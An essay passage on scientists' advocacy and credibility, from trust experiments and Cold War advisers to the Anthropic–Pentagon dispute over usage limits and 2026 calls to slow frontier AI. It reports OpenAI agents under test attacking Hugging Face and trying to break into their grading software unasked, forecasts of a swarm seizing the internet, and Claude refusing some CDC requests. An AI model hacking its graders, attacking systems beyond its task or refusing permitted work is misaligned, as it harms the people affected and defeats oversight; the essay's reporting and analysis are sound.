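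Respondents to the same survey gave defence and military technology the lowest priority of four goals for scientists' work, and thought it already got more attention from scientists than it deserved. Those who felt this most strongly trusted scientists less. The public may therefore be more sympathetic to a physicist who objects to a weapon than to one who proposes it, but this varies widely by country. The average priority for military research ranged from 1.88 out of 5 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

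Survey answers about scientists in general may not predict how people react to a particular scientist who says something they dislike. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in an experiment published in 2017. In the summer of 2014, they showed American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the team. The post had six versions, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that 1,235 people took part and that Wilson lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

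Kotcher's team concluded that climate scientists had considerable latitude to advocate. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017). The nuclear result suggests that what scientists recommended mattered more than whether they made a recommendation at all.

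Beall, Myers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Controversy matters* (2017), a study of 2,453 Americans and four topics. They later found errors in their data and published revised results in a 2019 *Correction*, which compares each scientist's credibility with that of a scientist who only gave information. A controversial recommendation about flu lowered credibility (a coefficient of −0.38), while a mild one raised it. A controversial recommendation about severe weather raised credibility (0.26), and one about climate change made almost no difference (−0.01).

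Open partisanship does more damage. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) studied the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020. In the summer of 2021 he randomly assigned Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design, and he analysed the answers of 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Donald Trump. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement greatly reduced trust in *Nature*. When offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37.1 per cent of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for one from *Nature*, and the endorsement lowered that share by 14.2 percentage points.

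The most recent experiments are by Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*. Each participant read about two environmental scientists, one of whom was an activist. In the first study, with 491 Americans, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. In the second, with 636 participants, police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway, while the other scientist taught and organised lectures. The table compares the results of both studies with Zhang's.

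| What people read | Who judged | What they judged | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist attends rallies | US adults | The scientist's competence | −0.15 |
| Scientist arrested at a blockade | US adults | The scientist's expertise | −0.63 |
| Scientist arrested at a blockade | US adults | Trust in the scientist's field | −0.25 |
| *Nature* endorsed Biden | Trump supporters | How well informed *Nature* is | −0.85 |
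| *Nature* endorsed Biden | Trump supporters | How well informed US scientists are | −0.13 |
| *Nature* endorsed Biden | Biden supporters | How well informed *Nature* is | +0.11 |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Only about 200 people read each of Kotcher's six versions. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.28 standard deviations, so the study would usually miss a difference as small as 0.15. Thürmer and colleagues could detect smaller effects because each participant judged both scientists. Seeing the two side by side may also have led people to exaggerate the difference between them.

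The choice of comparison also explains why studies disagree about whether activism reduces a scientist's credibility. Two earlier experiments found no loss, but according to Thürmer and colleagues, neither included a non-activist scientist. The new study reused the story of an arrested scientist from one of them, by Friedman, and readers in both studies rated that scientist's findings similarly credible, at 6.11 and 6.71 out of 10. Only the new study also included a scientist who just taught and did research, and readers rated that scientist's findings 8.15.

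Readers may have penalised even the milder activist for something other than activism. In the text they read, the activist said, "I don't see a strong divide between my research world and my activist world." Gerken would advise a scientist to say nearly the opposite. The experiment therefore doesn't show how readers would have treated a scientist who went to the same rallies but kept research and activism separate.

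Averages can also hide differences between audiences. In the arrest study, ratings of the findings fell from 7.79 to 5.98 among people who did not consider themselves activists, but only from 8.88 to 8.10 among self-described activists. Hyde (2026) argues in *Political polarization of trust in science* that trust and distrust in science have both grown, along political lines. If so, a finding of no average effect may combine gains in one political camp with losses in the other.

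How the scientist gives the advice matters too. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, ran three experiments in Germany, each with nearly 2,000 people, on closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves. Participants read a news item about a scientist who reported a finding and drew a policy conclusion in one of two styles. The "epistocrat" said that the evidence left no doubt and that politicians must listen. The "honest broker" saw good reasons for the policy but acknowledged other considerations and said that society should discuss how to weigh them.

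In the flight and wolf cases, readers trusted the modest scientist about 0.4 points more on a seven-point scale. In the school cases, the gain was smaller when the scientist recommended closing schools and absent when the scientist recommended opening them. The gain was generally largest among readers who disagreed with the recommendation. The experiment's honest brokers differed somewhat from Pielke's, since they still argued for a policy. The experiment therefore supports advocacy that admits its limits. Smyth's short 1949 statement, in which he admitted that he lacked special competence, is a good example.

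These studies provide little evidence about undeserved trust, because most measured only whether people believed the scientist less. The exception is Zhang, who checked whether *Nature*'s endorsement changed opinions of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic and use science. He found little evidence that it did, and his data were consistent with an effect of at most about 0.12 standard deviations. But nearly all the participants already had a firm opinion of the two men. An official who first hears of a new weapon from physicists has no opinion of it yet, and might be easier to sway.

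No experiment has used a secret committee, whose readers would not be the general public. *Advocacy*, a study of interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that speaking out could also damage a scientist's standing with colleagues, the people able to judge whether the work is objective. In a classified programme, that may be the more serious loss. But silence can also be damaging. In *They never appear on TV*, a study of attitudes to prominent scientists in South Africa and Germany, some people distrusted scientists who seemed too close to the government. One wrote that "they usually push government agendas".

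### Policing the numbers

Some institutions have tried to turn these ideas into rules. After the 1969 fight over the Safeguard missile defence system, the Operations Research Society of America investigated what expert witnesses had told Congress. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, many of them military. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported Safeguard, had complained to the society that the system's opponents used bad analysis. The two sides disagreed mainly about how many of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike. George Rathjens of MIT estimated about a quarter, and Wohlstetter about 5 per cent. The estimates depended on assumptions about the strength of the silos, the size of the Soviet warheads and whether the attackers could replace missiles that failed.

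In 1971 the society published its findings and guidelines for the profession. It largely sided with Wohlstetter on the calculation and criticised Rathjens and two of his allies, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, who had refused to take part. Under the guidelines, analysts could argue for a policy but should be open about their assumptions and keep analysis separate from advocacy. Whatever their position, they were forbidden to use numbers carelessly or misleadingly.

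That rule is sensible and guards well against borrowed authority, because it holds experts to account for exactly the claims that laymen can't check. In practice, though, the inquiry concentrated on a question that Wohlstetter had chosen, and many people saw the result as a verdict on the opponents' whole case. If 5 per cent of the missiles survived, 50 would be left, compared with 250 if a quarter survived. A government can't calculate whether 50 missiles, along with its bombers and submarines, are enough to deter an attack. The question also left out the argument that Safeguard would encourage the Soviet Union to build more warheads. A professional society that can judge only the arithmetic will discipline people for arithmetical mistakes while worse errors of strategy pass without comment. Scientists who expect an inquiry may also decide not to testify.

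### The adviser as campaigner

Britain's rules for advisers came out of a dispute over drugs. A 1971 Act created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and required it to advise ministers on what it thought should be done. So nobody could object to the council making recommendations, as they could with the General Advisory Committee, whose Act mentioned only scientific and technical matters. In May 2008, ministers rejected the council's advice on classifying cannabis. David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist, became its chairman later that year, and in February 2009 ministers rejected its advice on ecstasy too. In a lecture published that October, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, and criticised the cannabis decision. Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, dismissed him on 30 October, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a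 campaigner against government policy. Several members of the council resigned.

Johnson's objection to Nutt resembled the Nixon administration's complaint about Richard Garwin, that an adviser had opposed the government in public. Johnson did not accuse Nutt of leaving his field. His objection was weaker than the one to Garwin, because the council's advice was already published and Nutt revealed nothing confidential.

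Nutt's claim did contain a value judgment, however. In a study he published with two colleagues in 2010, a group of experts scored twenty drugs on sixteen kinds of harm and decided how much each kind should count. Alcohol scored worst, with 72 points out of 100 against 55 for heroin, because of the harm it did to people other than the drinker. Heroin and crack cocaine scored higher on harm to users. A minister who cared mainly about users could have accepted all the pharmacology and still rejected the ranking.

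The government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, published in March 2010, let independent advisers publish their research, talk to the press and make their advice public even when it conflicts with policy. Advisers must say in what capacity they are speaking, which is close to Gerken's rule, and must respect the government's right to weigh factors other than science. Neither side may act to undermine mutual trust, but this rule is vague enough that in a dispute like Nutt's, the minister and the adviser could each accuse the other of breaking it.

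For weapons, the larger gap in these principles is that they make the freedom to speak subject to confidentiality. They would not have let the members of the General Advisory Committee publish anything more than they could in 1949. But ministers would have promised to respect the members' independence, which might have made it more awkward to list a member's opinions among the charges against his security clearance.

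### Informing without prescribing

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a different rule. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel may say that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030, but not that governments ought to choose 1.5 degrees. This is the middle version of the rule about experts, which forbids recommendations.

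The rule lets governments that disagree about much else accept the same account of the facts, but it has two drawbacks. First, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and in 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income because the grouping had implications for who should pay. Second, a ban on open recommendations can encourage hidden ones. Pielke has accused the panel itself of stealth issue advocacy. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that it had slipped assumptions into its analysis.

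Two newer scientific reviews of artificial intelligence follow the same model. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and which first appeared in full in January 2025, assesses what the technology can do and how it might cause harm, but makes no policy recommendations. Bengio argues for strict controls on AI separately, in his own name. In August 2025 the United Nations created a forty-member scientific panel and asked it for an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The UN limited the panel to non-military matters, so it can't advise governments on what an AI weapon would do or whether to build one.

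Under the climate panel's rule, Fermi and Rabi could not have written that the Super was evil, but they could have stated most of their case as a conditional. If the President thought it wrong to kill civilians on the scale the Super would, and if the Soviet Union had no military targets large enough for it, then he had no acceptable use for the weapon. The physicists would have vouched for its size, the generals could have corrected them about the targets, and Truman would have had to answer the moral question himself.

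An official might reasonably want to know that people asked to help build a weapon think it would be wrong to do so. Advisers can say this in a signed personal statement that gives their reasons and is kept separate from their estimates. Those estimates should be the same as if they had wanted the weapon built.

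## Should AI researchers and companies set limits on military uses of their work?

The General Advisory Committee could only advise Truman, who was free to ignore it. An AI company, by contrast, can refuse to sell a model to the military or forbid certain uses as a condition of sale, and its engineers can refuse to work on the model. Whether they overstep by doing so depends partly on their role, because advisers, employees, contractors and citizens have different duties.

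| Standing | What they owe | How they could overstep |
|---|---|---|
| Government adviser | Honest, confidential answers to the government's questions | Bending an estimate, breaking a confidence or, on the stricter rules, recommending anything |
| Company employee | Work and discretion, owed to the employer | Sabotage or leaks, but hardly by objecting to the work |
| Contractor | Whatever it agreed to supply | Breaking the contract or secretly altering the product |
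| Citizen | Obedience to the law | Hardly at all by voicing an opinion |

Critics charged that the advisers on Oppenheimer's committee had exceeded their official role. An engineer who tells her manager that the company shouldn't build targeting software has no such role to exceed, and neither does a company that is still negotiating a contract.

American free speech law makes some of the same distinctions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government may restrain its employees' speech in ways it could not restrain the public's. Courts give the government similar latitude with contractors when it acts as a customer, for instance by ending a contract. They then weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in getting its work done. A contractor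 that criticises the Pentagon therefore has less protection than a citizen who says the same thing. The First Amendment does not protect an engineer at a private company against her employer.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use software to identify objects such as vehicles in drone video, because its analysts could not watch it all. Google was one of the contractors. When its staff found out, some wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that the company would never build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by early April 2018, when The New York Times published it, and about 4,000 eventually signed. About a dozen employees resigned.

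Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The signatories had already argued that the military could easily put the software to other uses after delivery. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's reputation and make it harder to recruit. Their main objection was moral and required no knowledge of drone warfare. Robert Work, who had set up the project as deputy secretary of defense, countered on moral grounds too, with the serious argument that the same analysis might save the lives of soldiers and civilians.

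In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. A few days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, in which Google promised not to build weapons or surveillance systems that violated international norms. He said the company would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors. Since the protest changed Google's policy without stopping the government's project, the staff do not seem to have usurped anybody's authority.

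On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Its senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. Officials have seldom told scientists to keep strategic judgments of this kind to themselves. Google's staff had less leverage by then. In April 2024 the company had dismissed about fifty people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its workforce access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

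### Two limits on Claude

Negotiations over the same platform led to a much bigger dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lin set out the undisputed facts in her order. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Under the terms, military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision. Those limits were in place when the department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

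In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies.

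Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree to the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to its terms.

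The government's response went far beyond finding another supplier:

- On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out.
- About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no authority for this.
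- In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.

Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told him by email that the two sides were "very close".

The military still used Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Defense Department was close to moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

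### Two courts and two readings

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The first statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. In her order of 27 August, Lin found that this statute was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Michael had warned in a memorandum that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once it was running on the department's systems, and the government stopped defending Michael's claim. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. But she also said the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

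The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the second statute, which covers risks from "any person". In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority found it enough that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and cost lives, even without bad intent. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malice.

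The majority relied partly on two incidents that Lin had found unpersuasive. In one, a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Steptoe, the majority believed the company had said the operation would violate its terms. Lin, however, found that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection, and that nobody had tried to stop the operation.

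The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin thought the contract dispute alone would not have led to the measures. She pointed out that the limits had caused no alarm for two years, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. If Lin is right, officials punished Anthropic for something close to advice, rather than responding to an attempt at control, as the appeals court's account implies.

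On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant a rehearing. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so the department can still keep Claude out of its contracts.

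### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and said that the president and the American people should decide such things, "not unelected tech executives". Critics could have made the same democratic argument against the advisers of 1949, but it has more force against a supplier. A commander whose staff have built their planning around Claude can't set aside a contract clause as easily as Truman could set aside the committee's report, and may not have time to find another model during a war.

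Contract terms can also be vague. Officials and company lawyers may disagree about how much data makes surveillance "mass", or how much a human has to do before a weapon stops being autonomous. Whoever interprets the terms has some power over a military operation. If the law permits something it shouldn't, the usual remedy in a democracy is to change the law.

Anthropic replied that it had not tried to run anything. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, a company that declines to sell is deciding about its own conduct, and the department remains as free to conduct the surveillance or build the weapon with someone else's model. The Göttingen physicists made the same kind of decision in 1957 when they pledged not to work on nuclear weapons.

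Sellers also commonly put conditions on use. When the United States sells weapons to other countries, it restricts what they may do with them, and nobody thinks this puts it in command of their armies. A critic can reply that those conditions are set by Congress, which voters can replace, while Amodei was not elected. But Anthropic never claimed to speak for voters, and it needed only the right to decide what it would sell, which companies have unless a law takes it away.

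### What kind of reasons were they?

Anthropic and the department each gave several reasons, and only some of them concerned technology.

| Who | Reason | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably | Technical, with a moral view of how bad mistakes are |
| Anthropic | Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended | Technical |
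| Anthropic | Existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance | Legal and political |
| Anthropic | Some uses of AI can undermine democratic values | Moral and political |
| Department | It needs every lawful use, and no supplier should have a veto | Political |
| Department | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Technical, later abandoned |
| Department | Claude might refuse a task in combat | Technical and strategic |
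| Department | Anthropic had become hostile in the press | A judgment of character |

Anthropic's list contains little about strategy, the subject on which Robb pressed Oppenheimer hardest. The company did not argue, as the majority had in 1949, that the country would be safer without the weapon. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the department that the limits came from knowing how the models behave, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in military operations. That was only part of the explanation, because the company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

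Asking whether an objection would still hold if the model worked perfectly helps separate the technical reasons from the moral ones. Amodei said that some uses were beyond what "today's technology" could do safely and reliably. If Claude became as reliable as a good soldier, much of Anthropic's stated case against autonomous weapons would disappear. Its case against mass surveillance is mainly moral and political, and would get stronger, because a government can do more harm to its citizens with a system that works.

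Even the objection about reliability includes a value judgment, for the reason Rudner gave. The formula that explained the two advisers' disagreement over the Super applies here too. If a company thinks a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed one, it will require an autonomous weapon to be right about its target with a probability above 0.99. If the department thinks it is only 9 times as bad, it will require a probability above 0.9. So if both agree from the tests that a system is right 95 per cent of the time, the company will call it unreliable and the department will call it ready.

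Anthropic probably knows more than the department about how Claude fails, while the department knows more about the harm a missed attack would do. Neither is an authority on how much worse it is to kill the wrong person than to miss an attack. Anthropic's technical knowledge entitles it to be heard on the error rate, and the department would be reckless not to ask. To justify a refusal, Anthropic also has to say that it doesn't want to help cause the deaths it expects, which is a moral reason a company can have without special expertise.

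The government also used the model's unreliability to support its own position. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They took this as a reason to let the department exclude Claude. It is also a fair reason not to let Claude decide whom to kill, as Anthropic had argued.

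### Is refusing to supply closer to advice or to control?

Advice works only if it persuades an official, but a refusal takes effect whether or not the official agrees, so it is a form of control. The amount of control is what matters, and it varies a good deal among the measures in this dispute.

Unlike refusing to sell, selling with conditions lets a company limit what the buyer does, but only if the buyer agrees. Anthropic's conditions were weak in practice. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, and because it could not see what the department typed into Claude, it might never have found out if the department had broken them.

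Case-by-case approval would be much closer to a veto. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer was presumably a concession, but a badly chosen one. Commanders know beforehand what a flat ban prohibits, but if the company granted exceptions by phone, an executive in San Francisco might have to judge a military operation while it was happening, which Amodei said the company did not do.

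Refusals trained into the model are even harder to defend as mere non-participation. An official can read a contract's limits in advance but may discover a trained refusal only when he needs an answer. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasonably worried about this, although the department tests each new model before using it and could find many such refusals. A company that wants to limit military use should put its limits in the contract, where the buyer can read them and refuse to sign. If it also trains the model to decline certain tasks, it should say which ones.

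A refusal also gives a company less control if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth said on 24 February that he had many other vendors. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal gave it no veto. In the same meeting he raised the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic's services as essential. If they were essential, the refusal did restrict the military, but the government had a law for that situation and could have tried to use it openly. It is uncertain whether a court would let officials force a company to supply an AI model without its restrictions.

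The position would change if every capable supplier imposed the same limits, because the department would then have no alternative supplier. This may be plausible. OpenAI says its contracts with the department allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". If its description of the contracts is accurate, the department accepted from OpenAI limits much like those it called a veto when another company insisted on them. The two sets of limits may not be equally binding, and Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

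Michael's explanation has also shifted. On 20 November he said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". According to the facts Lin found undisputed, Anthropic had insisted on only two limits, neither of them that broad. Michael may have been describing the terms before the negotiations. But a supplier that did forbid all weapons development would be of little use to many defence contractors, and the department would have a good reason to buy from someone else.

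Anthropic did not break the weak version of the rule, that experts should not decide, because the department kept the decision, rejected the company's terms and began replacing its product. The department could have stopped there, but it also designated Anthropic a risk, which stopped other companies from using Claude in their defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A contractor that expects such treatment has a reason not to share its doubts about a system's reliability, and the department would then lose technical advice as well as moral objections.

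Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google saw the same danger and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit "in their personal capacities", not on behalf of their employers. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would chill "professional debate" among those best placed to understand how the technology might go wrong.

A company's refusal is still a poor way to settle what the military may do with AI. Google dropped its pledge when its executives changed their minds, and Anthropic's limits apply only to customers who use Claude. Amodei complains that surveillance law has not kept up with the technology. Congress could fix that, and it could forbid a use of AI no matter who supplied the model. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Until Congress acts, a supplier that refuses to take part can't stop the department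 from finding another that will.

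## Do AI researchers overstep when they call for slower development?

Anthropic's two limits applied only to its own product. During 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than a thousand other people in the industry asked for a way to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, which would bind every company and perhaps every country. A slowdown would affect the balance of power with China, the arrival of new medicines and the value of several very large companies, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on any of these. The people calling for it were not speaking as government advisers, so they had no official role to exceed, but they could still overstep by claiming more authority than their knowledge gives them.

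### A letter, an essay and a paper

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could start to improve so quickly that people would no longer be able to understand or control the new systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing development. The letter initially had 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later put the number at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, reproduces its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

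The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed it, saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Stopping short of that request made the letter easier to sign and its advice more modest than the 1949 majority's statement that a Super "should never be produced".

Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reprints, compared the letter's signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed within a day. That is about 4 per cent of the three workforces combined. Many of the signers were senior, and nobody knows what the rest of the staff thought. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape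 the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it wasn't a staff revolt like Google's over Project Maven.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to break into the software grading them, without being asked to do either. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

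Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation but still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One principle was a speed limit. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.

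The third statement, also from September, was the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI. By an intelligence explosion they mean AI speeding up its own progress until years of advance take months or less. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which follows a report in The Guardian, they want governments to make companies report how far they have automated their research, find ways to limit an extremely fast pace, and prepare for an explosion anyway. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, quotes their warning that in the most extreme case, losing control of AI systems could lead to human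 extinction.

The paper's 22 authors had a wider range of expertise than the General Advisory Committee of 1949, which was criticized for being made up of physicists, chemists and engineers. Carroll Wilson's idea of a broader panel was not carried out. The 22 include an economist, Anton Korinek, a philosopher, Hilary Greaves, and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI, so the group had some competence in the parts of its subject outside computer science.

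### Sorting Amodei's claims

Amodei's September essay is the most useful of the three to analyze because he argues for a policy and gives his reasons in his own name.

| What Amodei wrote | Kind of judgment | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer | Technical | Rival companies and outside evaluators |
| A swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Technical forecast | Security specialists |
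| An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Technical forecast | Other safety researchers |
| AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Technical and medical forecast | Medical researchers |
| Commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom" | Economic | Economists |
| Coordinated pacing need not cost the United States its lead | Strategic and economic | Intelligence and trade officials |
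| Not building AI "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" | Strategic | Specialists on China |
| Building it "too fast is reckless" | Moral, given the technical forecasts | Anyone who accepts the forecasts |
| Society "must have a say in how this technology is used" | Moral and political | Anyone |

Amodei's alarming claims are technical. If he had kept to technical questions about AI, he could still have told the public that a swarm of agents might soon seize the internet, but he would have had to leave out the reassurance that America could slow down and stay ahead. His moral claims are milder, and hardly anybody disputes that recklessness is wrong. In 1949 the moral statements caused much of the trouble, but now people mostly argue about whether the forecasts are right and what China would do.

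The case for slower AI development depends on whether extra time would make AI safer, which is a question for specialists. If it would not, a slowdown would only postpone the benefits. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of that time. In his view, trying to make those models safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but today's models are good enough to learn from. An official could not work this out alone, so even a strict critic should want this kind of technical advice, though it comes with a recommendation.

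### Trump, Zuckerberg and the dissenting scientists

President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, within three days of Amodei's essay he called fear of AI a "hoax," asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Trump, like Truman, was entitled to reject the advice on its merits and question the motive behind it, and he did so without saying that researchers should stick to computing.

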